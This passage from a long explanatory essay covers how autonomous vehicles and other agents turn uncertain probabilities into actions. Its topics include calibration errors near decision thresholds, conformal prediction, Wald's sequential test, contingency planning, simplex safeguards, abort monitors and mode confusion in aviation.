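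Probabilities with a low average error can still be badly wrong near the threshold where the car's action changes. If dragging a person is 200 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should pull over only when the probability of a person underneath is below about 0.5%. Suppose a person is actually underneath in 3% of the collisions scored at 0.3%. If blocking a lane counts as 1 unit of harm, the car calculates an expected harm of 0.6 for pulling over and about 1 for staying put, so it pulls over. The true expected harms are 6 and 0.97. The car chooses the wrong action in all of these collisions, which adds an average of about 5 units of harm each time.

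The expected calibration error may not reveal this. For example, a fleet might have 1,000 collisions like these and another 1,000 that the software scores at 5%, of which 2.3% have a person underneath. A test with ten equal bands would put both groups in the band from 0 to 10%. The average stated probability and the observed frequency in that band are both 2.65%, so the measured error is zero even though half the cars take the wrong branch.

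*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure that would reveal the fault. The measure is how much a decision-maker loses on one fixed decision by acting on the original predictions instead of corrected ones. In this example, the loss is about 2.5 units per collision.

Errors far from the threshold, by contrast, don't change the car's action. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about reject options: when the threshold for giving a label is 80%, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

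In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) found a gap of this kind in road images. They trained a program to estimate the probability that each box drawn by a camera-based object detector contains a real object. The calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points on ordinary driving images, but in photographs of fog, 17% of the boxes scored near 9.1% contained real objects. If ten false alarms are as bad as one missed object, a car should discard boxes scored below 9.1%. In fog, it would then discard some boxes it should keep.

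### A threshold for each label

Chow's rule rejects a case when its highest probability is below a single threshold. The rule is optimal when the probabilities are exact, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that it can be suboptimal when they are not.

If a classifier exaggerates the probability of "side impact" and understates the probability of "loose debris", then with a 90% threshold for both, it will accept doubtful side impacts and reject debris that it has identified correctly. Raising the threshold would make it reject more debris, and lowering it would make it accept more doubtful side impacts. Fumera and his co-authors therefore give each label its own threshold, which might be 95% for side impacts and 80% for debris.

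They proved that, for any rejection rate, some set of separate thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This follows because setting all the thresholds to the same value reproduces Chow's rule. In practice, any improvement depends on whether designers can find better values from limited data.

Fumera and colleagues tested this on remote-sensing images of farmland in the UK, with two classifiers that sorted pixels into five classes such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave a better trade-off between accuracy and rejection for both classifiers, at rejection rates of up to 20%. But the researchers set the thresholds using the same test pixels they reported results on. This favours a method with five thresholds over a method with one, so the gain on new images might be smaller.

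Separate thresholds also work well only if the classifier's errors on each label are consistent. If it overestimates the probability of a side impact in daylight and underestimates it at night, no single threshold for that label will suit both conditions.

### Perception models and their repairs

Modern detectors need correction even in familiar conditions. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on nuScenes, a public collection of city driving data, and on versions of that data with ten kinds of artificial corruption, each at three levels of severity.

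One of the repairs they tried, temperature scaling, is popular because it is simple. A neural network usually gives each label a raw score $z_c$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a constant $T$ first:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit cases the network did not train on. A $T$ above 1 reduces overconfidence. For example, if there are two labels and their raw scores differ by 4, setting $T = 2$ lowers the leading label's probability from 98% to 88%. The order of the labels stays the same, so an agent that picks the most likely label behaves as before, but one that also weighs how bad each mistake would be may choose differently.

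Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the frequency observed among cases with similar scores, while making sure that a higher score never leads to a lower probability. The table shows the calibration errors in percentage points, with a separate correction for each class of object:

| Repair | Camera, ordinary data | Camera, corrupted data | Lidar, ordinary data | Lidar, corrupted data |
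|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Both repairs lowered the error on corrupted data by roughly as many points as on ordinary data, but much more error remained on the corrupted data. The corruption is a distribution shift, which means that the cases a system is used on differ from the cases it was built on. A repair learned in clear weather applies the same correction in snow, where the detector may be overconfident to a different degree.

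We can learn little about an extreme threshold from even the best figures in the table. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged their results over detections above various cut-offs. The lowest cut-off was 5%, so they left out any detection with a probability of 0.3%.

### Language models

How far to trust a language model's stated probability depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer. Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer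 than several models that beat it.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Shifting every probability by the same amount can't correct both errors.

Calibration errors at high confidence are a particular problem for an agent that acts alone whenever its confidence passes a threshold. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that almost all the models it covers had their worst calibration errors at the two highest levels of confidence. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of less than one percentage point at the top level. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

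Buyers may struggle to find out whether an agent's probabilities are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that the developers' reports it surveyed cover dozens of capability and safety tests, but not calibration. Scale Labs includes calibration errors in its published results for the test Humanity's Last Exam, but it ranks the models by accuracy.

### Decision calibration

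Calibrating every probability is hard when there are many labels. Among all the cases with the same list of probabilities, each label must be correct as often as the list implies. The number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so there is rarely enough data to check them all.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker condition called decision calibration. It requires the predictions to give the right average cost for the actions that an agent takes. If $b(x)$ is the branch chosen after observing $x$, $\hat{p}$ is the agent's estimate and $S$ is the true state, the condition is

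$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s \hat{p}(s \mid x)\,C(b(x),s)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[C(b(x),S)\big]$$

The left side is the cost the agent predicts, and the right side is the cost it incurs. The equation has to hold for every cost matrix with a given number of branches, and for every rule that would be optimal under one of those matrices. A hospital can then change its costs without a new predictor. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) restates the condition for systems that estimate the loss of each action directly.

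Engineers check the agent's probabilities by grouping past cases by the branch the agent would choose. In each group, the average predicted probability of every state should match how often that state occurred. For example, if the car would pull over in 1,000 past collisions, it might give an average probability of 0.3% that a person was underneath. If a person was underneath in 30 of them, or 3%, the average prediction was 2.7 percentage points too low.

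The repair adds that gap to the group's predictions, raising them to about 3%, so the car now stays put. Changing the predictions also changes the groups, so the algorithm finds the grouping with the largest remaining gap, corrects it, and repeats until all the gaps are small. Zhao and colleagues prove that the amount of data the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of labels and actions.

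They tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, using a network that sorted them into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. Before the repair, a hospital relying on the network would generally have had a much greater loss than predicted. Afterwards, the predicted and actual losses almost matched, but the decisions improved only slightly. The method also helped, though less, on a standard set of everyday images in 1,000 categories.

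In practice the match is approximate, and the permitted error is proportional to the largest losses in the matrix. With a loss of 200 for dragging someone, a tolerance of 1% allows an error of 2, twice the loss for blocking a lane. When losses are this unequal, designers need a far smaller tolerance and therefore more data. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the guarantee applies to the average over a population, so an individual patient's treatment could still have a high expected loss.

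### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels with a stated chance of containing the true one, rather than an exact probability for each label. Suppose engineers want that chance to be 90%. They take 99 past collisions whose true states they know and that the classifier did not train on. They score each collision as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to its true state, so a high score means the true state looked unlikely. They then take the 90th smallest score, which might be 0.85.

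For a new collision, the set includes every label with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the new collision is comparable to the old ones, the score of its true state is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the set contains the true state. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce larger sets.

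The agent still has to choose a branch. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) starts by applying the minimax rule only to the labels in the set. Earlier research had shown that, with suitably built sets, this is the best policy for an agent that wants a guarantee on its results in, say, 90% of cases.

In the earlier example with three states, the car gives 60% to a side impact, 37% to loose debris and 3% to a person underneath. The 90% set contains only the first two. The costs from that example lead to these results:

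| Branch | Worst cost within the 90% set | Worst cost over all three labels | Worst expected cost, allowing for a 10% miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 1 | 200 | 20.9 |
| Drive on | 10 | 400 | 49.0 |
| Stay put | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Pulling over looks best within the set because the set omits the one state in which pulling over would be disastrous. The guarantee still holds, but the 10% of cases it doesn't cover can include the most harmful ones.

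The last column follows an idea in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026), which assumes that the true state is in the set with at least 90% probability but may otherwise be anything. For pulling over, the calculation is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 200 = 20.9$, so the car stays put. The paper also points out that the usual methods are designed to make sets small, which need not produce good decisions.

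A guarantee that holds only on average can also hide one unsafe action. If a car is right in all of the 900 collisions where it stays put but in only half of the 100 where it pulls over, it is still right 95% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore set a separate requirement for each action. They tested their method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and a permitted error rate of 5%. It was the only method in the comparison that met the requirement for every action, and it made fewer critical errors. However, the sets of diagnoses it produced were not very informative, since they contained an average of 3.4 of the four possibilities.

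### Rare labels in the 2026 benchmark

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured how often ordinary conformal prediction includes a rare label in its prediction sets when that label is correct. They tested seven types of classifier on 15 datasets covering subjects such as fraud, disease and machine failure, with a target of including the correct label in 90% of all cases. When the rare label was correct, the sets included it only 30.5% of the time on average. For failures in the air-pressure systems of lorries, which made up 1.7% of the records, the figure fell below 1% with some classifiers. The common cases were so numerous that the method could miss nearly every failure and still meet its overall target.

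The remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each label, using only past cases with that label. This raised the average coverage of rare labels to 92.2%. The system acted alone when a set contained exactly one label and sent all other cases to a person. Referrals rose from 12.5% to 38.3% of cases, and a version designed to further reduce costs referred 71.9%.

The reported savings are less certain than the improvement in coverage. With a missed case costing 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, Singh and colleagues give an average cost of 0.313 for their method and 0.510 for a cost-based threshold. Elsewhere they list 0.021 and 0.340 for the same two methods. The 0.021 can't include the cost of reviews, because reviewing 71.9% of cases at 0.5 each would add 0.36 by itself. Leaving out review costs doesn't explain the threshold's two figures, because that rule never uses reviews.

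Separate cut-offs also require enough examples of the rare label. To promise that a set will contain "person underneath" in 99.5% of the collisions where someone is underneath, engineers need at least 199 recordings of such collisions. With fewer, they can keep the promise only by including the label in every set. The federal reports on Cruise's cars included only five pedestrian collisions of any kind.

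### When conditions change

The conformal guarantee holds only if new cases are comparable to the old ones. Taylor and colleagues applied a related method to their road images, choosing a confidence threshold that should have limited missed objects to 20%. When they set the threshold using images from clear days and applied it to images taken at night, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects.

Thresholds set on night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than a planner could realistically brake for. The car must also recognise the conditions it is in, and the programs Taylor and colleagues tried for estimating the weather from camera images could not reliably identify fog.

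### Situations outside the list

Calibration and conformal prediction both assume that the true state is one of the labels. If it isn't, a wrong label can still get a high probability. Suppose one object has raw scores of 12, 5 and 5 for three labels, and another has 2, −5 and −5. The first label gets a probability of 99.8% in both cases, because only the differences between the scores matter. The second object may match all three labels poorly, but the agent can't tell this from the probability.

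Being unsure which known label applies is therefore a different problem from meeting something that no label covers. A car's probabilities will show that it can't tell a van from a lorry, but they may not show that it has met something its designers never listed. Uber's software in Tempe did not include crossing the road among the goals it could assign to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so no spread of probabilities over the available goals could have represented what the woman was doing.

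Singh and colleagues treat an empty conformal set, in which no label passes its cut-off, as a sign of an unfamiliar case. This is doubtful for their method. With two labels whose probabilities add up to one, the set is empty only when neither probability is high enough, as with a split of 55 to 45, which indicates doubt between known labels. An unfamiliar case scored at 99 to 1 would normally get a set with one label, and the system would act on it.

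A better approach is to measure an object's familiarity separately from its label. Beemelmanns and colleagues recorded the internal features their detectors computed for correctly detected objects in the training data, and fitted a statistical model of how densely those features cluster. A new object is unfamiliar if its features fall in a sparse region, whatever its label probabilities. They used this measure to adjust each object's calibration.

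The adjustment reduced classification calibration errors for every repair tested on corrupted data, but often only slightly. With isotonic regression, the error fell from 7.4 to 7.2 percentage points for the camera and from 7.1 to 6.9 for the lidar. The adjustment helped more with a camera detector calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, reducing the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points. These tests involved known kinds of object in poor conditions or a new city, so they don't show how often the measure would catch a kind of object that the designers left out.

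Language models show some ability to recognise what they can't know. ConfidenceBench includes questions such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. The models tended to state 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, and even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these questions. But the correct answer was always one of the options, so these questions also test doubt between listed answers.

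Even a good novelty detector would raise mostly false alarms if novel situations are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of novel situations and 5% of familiar ones, and one situation in 1,000 is novel. Only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. If each false alarm makes the car block a lane needlessly, the detector is still worthwhile when catching a novel situation prevents more harm than about 53 needlessly blocked lanes would cause.

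## When should the agent commit to a script, and can it act before then?

An agent can usually make several observations before choosing a script. A car's cameras take new images many times a second, and each image can raise or lower the estimated probability that someone is underneath the car. Waiting for more images makes a mistake less likely but keeps the lane blocked for longer, so designers have to decide how much evidence the car needs before it commits to a script.

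### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald solved a basic form of this problem in the 1940s, originally for quality control in factories. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, in this case that a person is under the car and that nobody is. After $n$ observations, the agent calculates how much likelier they are if a person is there:

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{person})}{P(x_i \mid \text{nobody})}$$

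It keeps observing while this ratio lies between a lower limit $B$ and an upper limit $A$. It concludes that a person is there if the ratio reaches $A$, and that nobody is if it falls to $B$. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false positives and $\beta$ the acceptable rate of false negatives, Wald's approximate limits are

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 10% and $\beta$ at 1%, $A$ is 9.9 and $B$ is 1/90. The agent can conclude that someone is there when the evidence is about ten times as likely if someone is there as if nobody is. To conclude that nobody is there, it needs evidence that is 90 times as likely if nobody is there as if someone is.

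Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, among all tests with error rates at least as low, this test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The result assumes independent observations, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives a recent treatment of it. The limits are only approximate because evidence arrives in discrete steps. Their formulas assume that the ratio lands exactly on a limit, but it usually jumps past, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains.

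Designers who have a cost matrix can use a version that starts from a prior probability and sets the limits from the costs of error and delay. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) credits this version to Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick in 1949. For the car, if dragging a person costs 200 and blocking a lane needlessly costs 1, the threshold for pulling over is a 1 in 201 probability that a person is underneath, or odds of 1 to 200. If the probability starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, the car needs evidence that is $200/19$, or about 10.5, times as likely if nobody is there as if somebody is. Three independent observations that each halve the odds give a factor of only 8, so the car needs four, which lower the probability to 1 in 305.

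But the car shouldn't always pull over as soon as the probability that someone is under it falls below 1 in 201, because another look is most valuable near the threshold. Suppose a look under the car comes up clear 90% of the time if nobody is there and 45% of the time if someone is. Each clear look then halves the odds that someone is there. Each look also adds a loss of 0.05 for the delay, and the car stays put for good after any look that isn't clear. Staying put without looking would mean a loss of 0.95.

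| Clear looks required before pulling over | Probability of a person by then | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65% | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.33% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.08% | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.04% | 0.79 |

Under the best of these rules, the car waits for six clear looks, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 1,200. That limit is six times as strict as the one for a car that must choose at once. If each look carried a penalty of 0.1, none of the rules would beat choosing immediately to stay put.

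*Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) cites work by Frazier and Yu showing that an agent with a deadline should accept weaker evidence as the deadline approaches. The agent also has to decide how long to wait for a slow observation. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) analyses delays that are usually short but occasionally very long. Under one such distribution, an answer takes at least one second and two on average. Giving up and trying again then saves time only if the agent first waits more than two seconds, because an agent that gives up sooner keeps abandoning answers that were about to arrive.

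### Observations that repeat the same error

Successive camera frames are seldom independent. If only one frame in five brings new information, the car needs about 20 clear frames instead of four. If mud on the lens would hide a person in 10% of cases, every frame in those cases looks clear. A run of clear frames, however long, is then at most ten times as likely when nobody is there as when someone is, and the car needs a ratio of 10.5. A different sensor would therefore help more than a longer wait. A car that treated the frames as independent would wrongly keep raising its estimate that nobody is there.

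The timing of errors therefore matters as well as their number. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of time the car detected the vehicle ahead. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a crash if each gap was short enough. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, so it miscalculates the vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it. A safety engineer can't work out how often such a run of errors will occur from the error rate for single frames.

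When observations depend on each other, the best stopping limits also shift with the latest observation. The gain from shifting them can be small. In an example with correlated measurements from *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2015), the best test needed 7.45 observations on average, compared with 7.73 for a test with fixed limits. It is more important to calculate the likelihood ratio correctly, without counting a repeated observation as new evidence.

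### Flickering labels and the price of steadiness

A probability that hovers near a limit can make the label flicker and the agent switch back and forth between scripts. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that detects roadworks so that a car can slow down. Only 19% of the state changes it reported matched a real one to within one second, although the boundaries of a work zone are often ambiguous. Its speed advice began an average of 2.7 seconds too early or too late, which is 75 metres at 100 km/h. The median error was 1.3 seconds, so a few large errors raised the average.

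One common remedy, hysteresis, uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving a script. The car might stop pulling over when the probability of a person rises above 0.5%, but start again only when it falls below 0.25%. Between those figures it keeps its current script. This means the car needs one more clear look before it can move, and in the meantime it sometimes stays put when pulling over would have a slightly lower expected cost. The designers should put the gap below 0.5%, because a car that kept pulling over until the probability reached 1% could run a script with an expected cost of 2 when staying put would have an expected cost of about 1.

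Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which makes the agent wait until a new label has lasted for a set period. This delays every response equally, however strong the evidence is. At 44 mph, the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, a car travels about 10 metres during a half-second dwell time, and Uber's action suppression lasted a full second. If the timer restarts whenever the label changes, the agent may never respond to a real hazard whose label keeps changing. Designers can reduce the danger by letting the agent enter a cautious script at once and making it wait only before leaving that script.

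Both remedies should steady the script without discarding the evidence. In the example above, a look is 5.5 times more likely to come back "not clear" if someone is underneath than if no one is. If eight looks alternate between "clear" and "not clear", each pair multiplies the odds that someone is there by 2.75, and all eight raise the probability from 5% to about 75%. An agent that resets its evidence whenever the label changes would learn almost nothing from the same looks. Uber's software made this mistake when it discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it relabelled her.

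### Scripts that cannot be undone

Starting the wrong script does less harm if the agent can still recover. Suppose a monitor could detect a trapped person just after the car began to pull over and stop it in time to prevent 90% of the harm. The harm from pulling over wrongly would fall from 200 to 20, and the threshold would rise from 1 in 201 to 1 in 21, or nearly 5%. Without that chance to recover, the car needs about ten times as much evidence before pulling over. In San Francisco, a monitor could probably have prevented much less of the harm, because the taxi began to drag the woman as soon as it moved.

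*Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) defines an objective for classifiers that can revise their decisions. It adds together penalties for a wrong final label, for the delay before the last decision, and for each change of decision. If the penalty for a change is small, the agent can act early and correct itself, but if it is large, the agent should wait longer or not switch at all.

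A car can therefore begin to slow gently on much weaker evidence than it needs for an emergency stop. The same reasoning favours staying put after a collision, because the car can still pull over a minute later but can't undo dragging someone. A one-off comparison of the consequences leaves out the value of being able to pull over later.

### Planning over the whole set of probabilities

An agent can also choose its next action without settling on a label at all. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of an agent that has to act without knowing the true state. It specifies how actions change the state and how likely each observation is in each state. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which gives every state a probability. After action $a$ and observation $o$, it updates the belief by

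$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a)\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$$

It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, counting the future:

$$V(b) = \min_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)\,C(a,s) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b')\Big]$$

The sum over states is the rule of least expected cost. The sum over observations accounts for what the agent will learn later and how it can use that knowledge, so an action may be worth taking just for the information it provides. Wald's problem is a small POMDP in which the state never changes and the only actions are to look again or choose one of two conclusions.

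Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation because the number of possible beliefs multiplies with every step. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by assuming that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. Its planner samples 64 possible futures for the surrounding traffic and looks eight seconds ahead, with a choice of nine manoeuvres every two seconds. It searches some of the 6,561 possible sequences for each future, then picks the opening manoeuvre with the best average result.

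On 272 difficult scenes with simulated traffic that reacted to the car, this planner scored 84.2 out of 100 and took 14 milliseconds to plan. Two earlier POMDP planners scored 83.1 and 82.8 and took 503 and 259 milliseconds. The improvement is therefore mostly in speed, which matters because driving software commonly replans every 100 milliseconds. The new system took 65 milliseconds including traffic forecasting.

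The simulator gave the planner the position of every road user, so these results cover uncertainty about what others will do, not about what an object is. Sampling also handles rare states badly. A future with a probability of 0.5% would be missing from 64 random samples about 73% of the time, and an agent can't plan for a future it hasn't sampled. Jin and colleagues partly address this by sampling dangerous behaviour more often when they refine the chosen path, and correcting the weights afterwards. They also assume that the planner will know everything after its next action, which gives it little reason to edge forward for a better view.

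### Several futures that share a first step

Contingency planning keeps a plan for each of several possible futures, and all the plans begin the same way. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this structure as a shared trunk with branches. The car follows the trunk while it is uncertain and commits to a branch only when it has more information. The paper gives 95% as an example of the probability at which a planner might treat another driver's intention as settled. That threshold would be far too low for a car deciding whether someone is underneath it.

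Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, give the mathematics. If $m$ is a possible future, $p(m)$ its probability and $u_m$ the car's controls in that future, the planner solves

$$\min \sum_m p(m)\,C_m(u_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_m(t) = \tilde{u}(t) \ \text{ for } t < L$$

Here $\tilde{u}$ is the shared first part, which lasts until time $L$. The planner weights speed and comfort in each future by that future's probability, but every branch must satisfy its own safety constraints, however unlikely it is. The planner needs a list of possibilities and their probabilities, so it can act without a label.

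They tested this in a simulated street where each pedestrian might step into the road. With three pedestrians who each have a 15% chance of crossing, the road is 61% likely to be clear. The planner brakes lightly, so that it can still stop if someone does cross. The table gives results for 20 pedestrians per kilometre, of whom 5% cross:

| Planner | Average cost | Average speed (m/s) | Planning time (ms) |
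|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that anyone uncertain will cross | 65.9 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Two branches | 30.8 | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| Knows in advance who will cross | 15.5 | 12.6 | 0.9 |

Branching more than halved the combined penalty for deviating from the desired speed and for accelerating or braking hard, while still guaranteeing that the car could stop. The benefit shrinks when danger is common. With 80 pedestrians per kilometre and a quarter of them crossing, five branches cut the penalty only from 127.6 to 115.7, and planning took five times as long. Each obstacle that may or may not exist also doubles the number of branches, so ten of them would need 1,024.

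Uncertainties also resolve at different times. A car may learn whether a cyclist is turning before it learns whether a van will pull out. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) therefore lets a plan branch repeatedly, as the car resolves each uncertainty.

The same approach can cover hidden road users. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 metres per second. With its permitted braking and a short delay, the car needs about 22 metres to stop, but at the crest it can see only 15 metres ahead. A planner that considered only visible traffic kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. The contingency planner slowed down in advance, to about 11 metres per second judging by the stopping distances. At each step, it accepted a new plan only if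 the car could still brake safely for anything that might be hidden. If it found no such plan, it used the braking manoeuvre it had already checked.

This guarantee assumes that the car correctly detects everything in view and that hidden vehicles stay within set limits on speed and braking. The possible scripts must also share a first step. Lamport's driver can slow down while deciding whether to steer left or right of the tree, but only if there is still enough road.

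### Safeguards that ignore the label

A car can avoid hitting an object without classifying it. According to *Perception Simplex* (2022), a safeguard against collisions needs only the object's distance and the line on the road that the car must not cross. Cruise's taxi followed this principle when it braked for "occupied space."

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs ordinary driving software with a simple detector that finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar measurements. Engineers can prove that the detector will find any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. This gives the car a maximum safe speed. When the driving software misses an obstacle, the safety layer takes over and brakes.

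In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the main software miss a parked obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road. The car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and stopped every time with it. They then put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless. The car finished all ten runs without a safety layer, but only one with the basic layer, an earlier design by the same group, which kept braking for the obstacle. With a new version that also used the main software's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car finished seven.

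That improvement depends on the unproven software's lane estimate. Bansal and colleagues argue that this doesn't weaken the original guarantee, because lane detection is independent of obstacle detection and the car needs correct lanes to drive safely anyway. But if the lane estimate put a real obstacle in the wrong lane, the car might ease off the accelerator instead of braking. The guarantee also covers only whether an obstacle exists, not whether a child at the kerb is about to run, and it can make the car stop for a harmless object that a good classifier would let it ignore.

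### Stopping a script that is already running

An abort monitor checks whether a script is going as expected and interrupts it if not, as the wheel-rotation check did in San Francisco. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the general form for robots. The monitor uses everything it has observed so far to score how far the run departs from a successful one, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches failures earlier but interrupts more runs that would have succeeded.

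False alarms accumulate because the monitor checks repeatedly. If it checks ten times a second and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt about 10% of sound scripts that last ten seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce these interruptions but would also delay necessary stops.

Monitors are also better at catching brief errors than lasting ones. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tested checks on whether the reported positions of road users were physically plausible. In one simulated scenario, the checks caught more than 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 metres. They caught fewer as the errors became more frequent and persisted over several frames, because an object that is always in the wrong place can still move plausibly.

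A monitor that waits for signs of failure may act too late. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast of what a robot's proposed action will lead to, so that the alarm can come before the action starts. The response can also be less drastic than a full stop. The safeguard in *ActFovea* (2026) can make a robot's movements smaller, carry out fewer of its planned actions before checking again, hold the robot still or abandon the task. Stopping is also a script, and it must end somewhere safe. A robot arm can usually freeze, but a car halfway through a lane change may be safer if it finishes.

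### The case for certifying scripts

Defenders of scripts can reply that these alternatives are much harder to approve because a planner produces a new manoeuvre for each situation. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues partly supports this. Methods that switch to a prepared response do most of their calculation in advance and need only a quick check on the road, whereas branching planners must solve a large problem at every step and enforce safety only for the futures in their model. Bansal and colleagues add that safety standards prohibit the part of a system responsible for safety from relying on machine-learning outputs that nobody can verify.

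This is a good argument for keeping the final safeguard simple, but not for letting one label choose the script. The guarantees that Zheng and colleagues describe for prepared responses also depend on the system identifying the situation correctly and in time. A safeguard that doesn't use the label avoids much of this problem because engineers can verify both what triggers it and what it does.

Zheng and colleagues expect future systems to combine a branching planner with a simple verified safeguard that can overrule it. The planner and safeguard have to be compatible. Nyberg and colleagues also added a safety check to the planner that ignored hidden traffic. The car then braked hard before the crest even when the road beyond was empty, and accelerated sharply until the check stopped it again. When the planner itself allowed for hidden traffic, the check never intervened.

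## Why do people lose track of which script is running?

A safeguard or an abort monitor can switch a machine from one script to another without instruction from a person. A pilot, driver or remote operator who supervises the machine then has to notice the change and work out what will happen next. People often fail at this, and most of the research on why comes from aviation, where pilots may have five or more automated ways just to change altitude. Each way is a mode, a state of the machine that determines how it behaves and responds to input. A script that an agent is running is a mode in the same sense.

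### From word processors to cockpits

Researchers first studied the problem in simple devices such as word processors. In one mode, typing a letter inserts it, and in another it replaces the letter already there. Someone who thinks the program is inserting text can erase a sentence by typing. This is a mode error, an action that suits one mode but is done in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, cite the psychologist Donald Norman's recipe for such errors, which is to change the rules so that people must do the same thing differently in different modes.

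The same kind of error can happen in a cockpit. In 1992 an Airbus A320 descended far too steeply near Strasbourg and crashed, killing 87 people. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) says the crew probably confused two descent modes that shared a display. They intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but in the active mode the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute.

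A word processor changes mode only when its user tells it to, but an airliner's flight management system can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when the pilot's commands would make it unsafe. Sarter and Woods argue that the older idea of mode error is too narrow for such machines, because a pilot can now contribute to an accident by doing nothing. They use the term mode awareness for a supervisor's ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do.

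Automatic changes are harder to follow because nothing prompts the person to look. A pilot who presses a button expects a change and can check that it happened. To catch an automatic change, the pilot has to predict it, which means knowing the rule that triggers it and how close the aircraft is to meeting the rule's conditions. The signs of the change may also be spread across several displays, and the aircraft may not visibly respond until much later.

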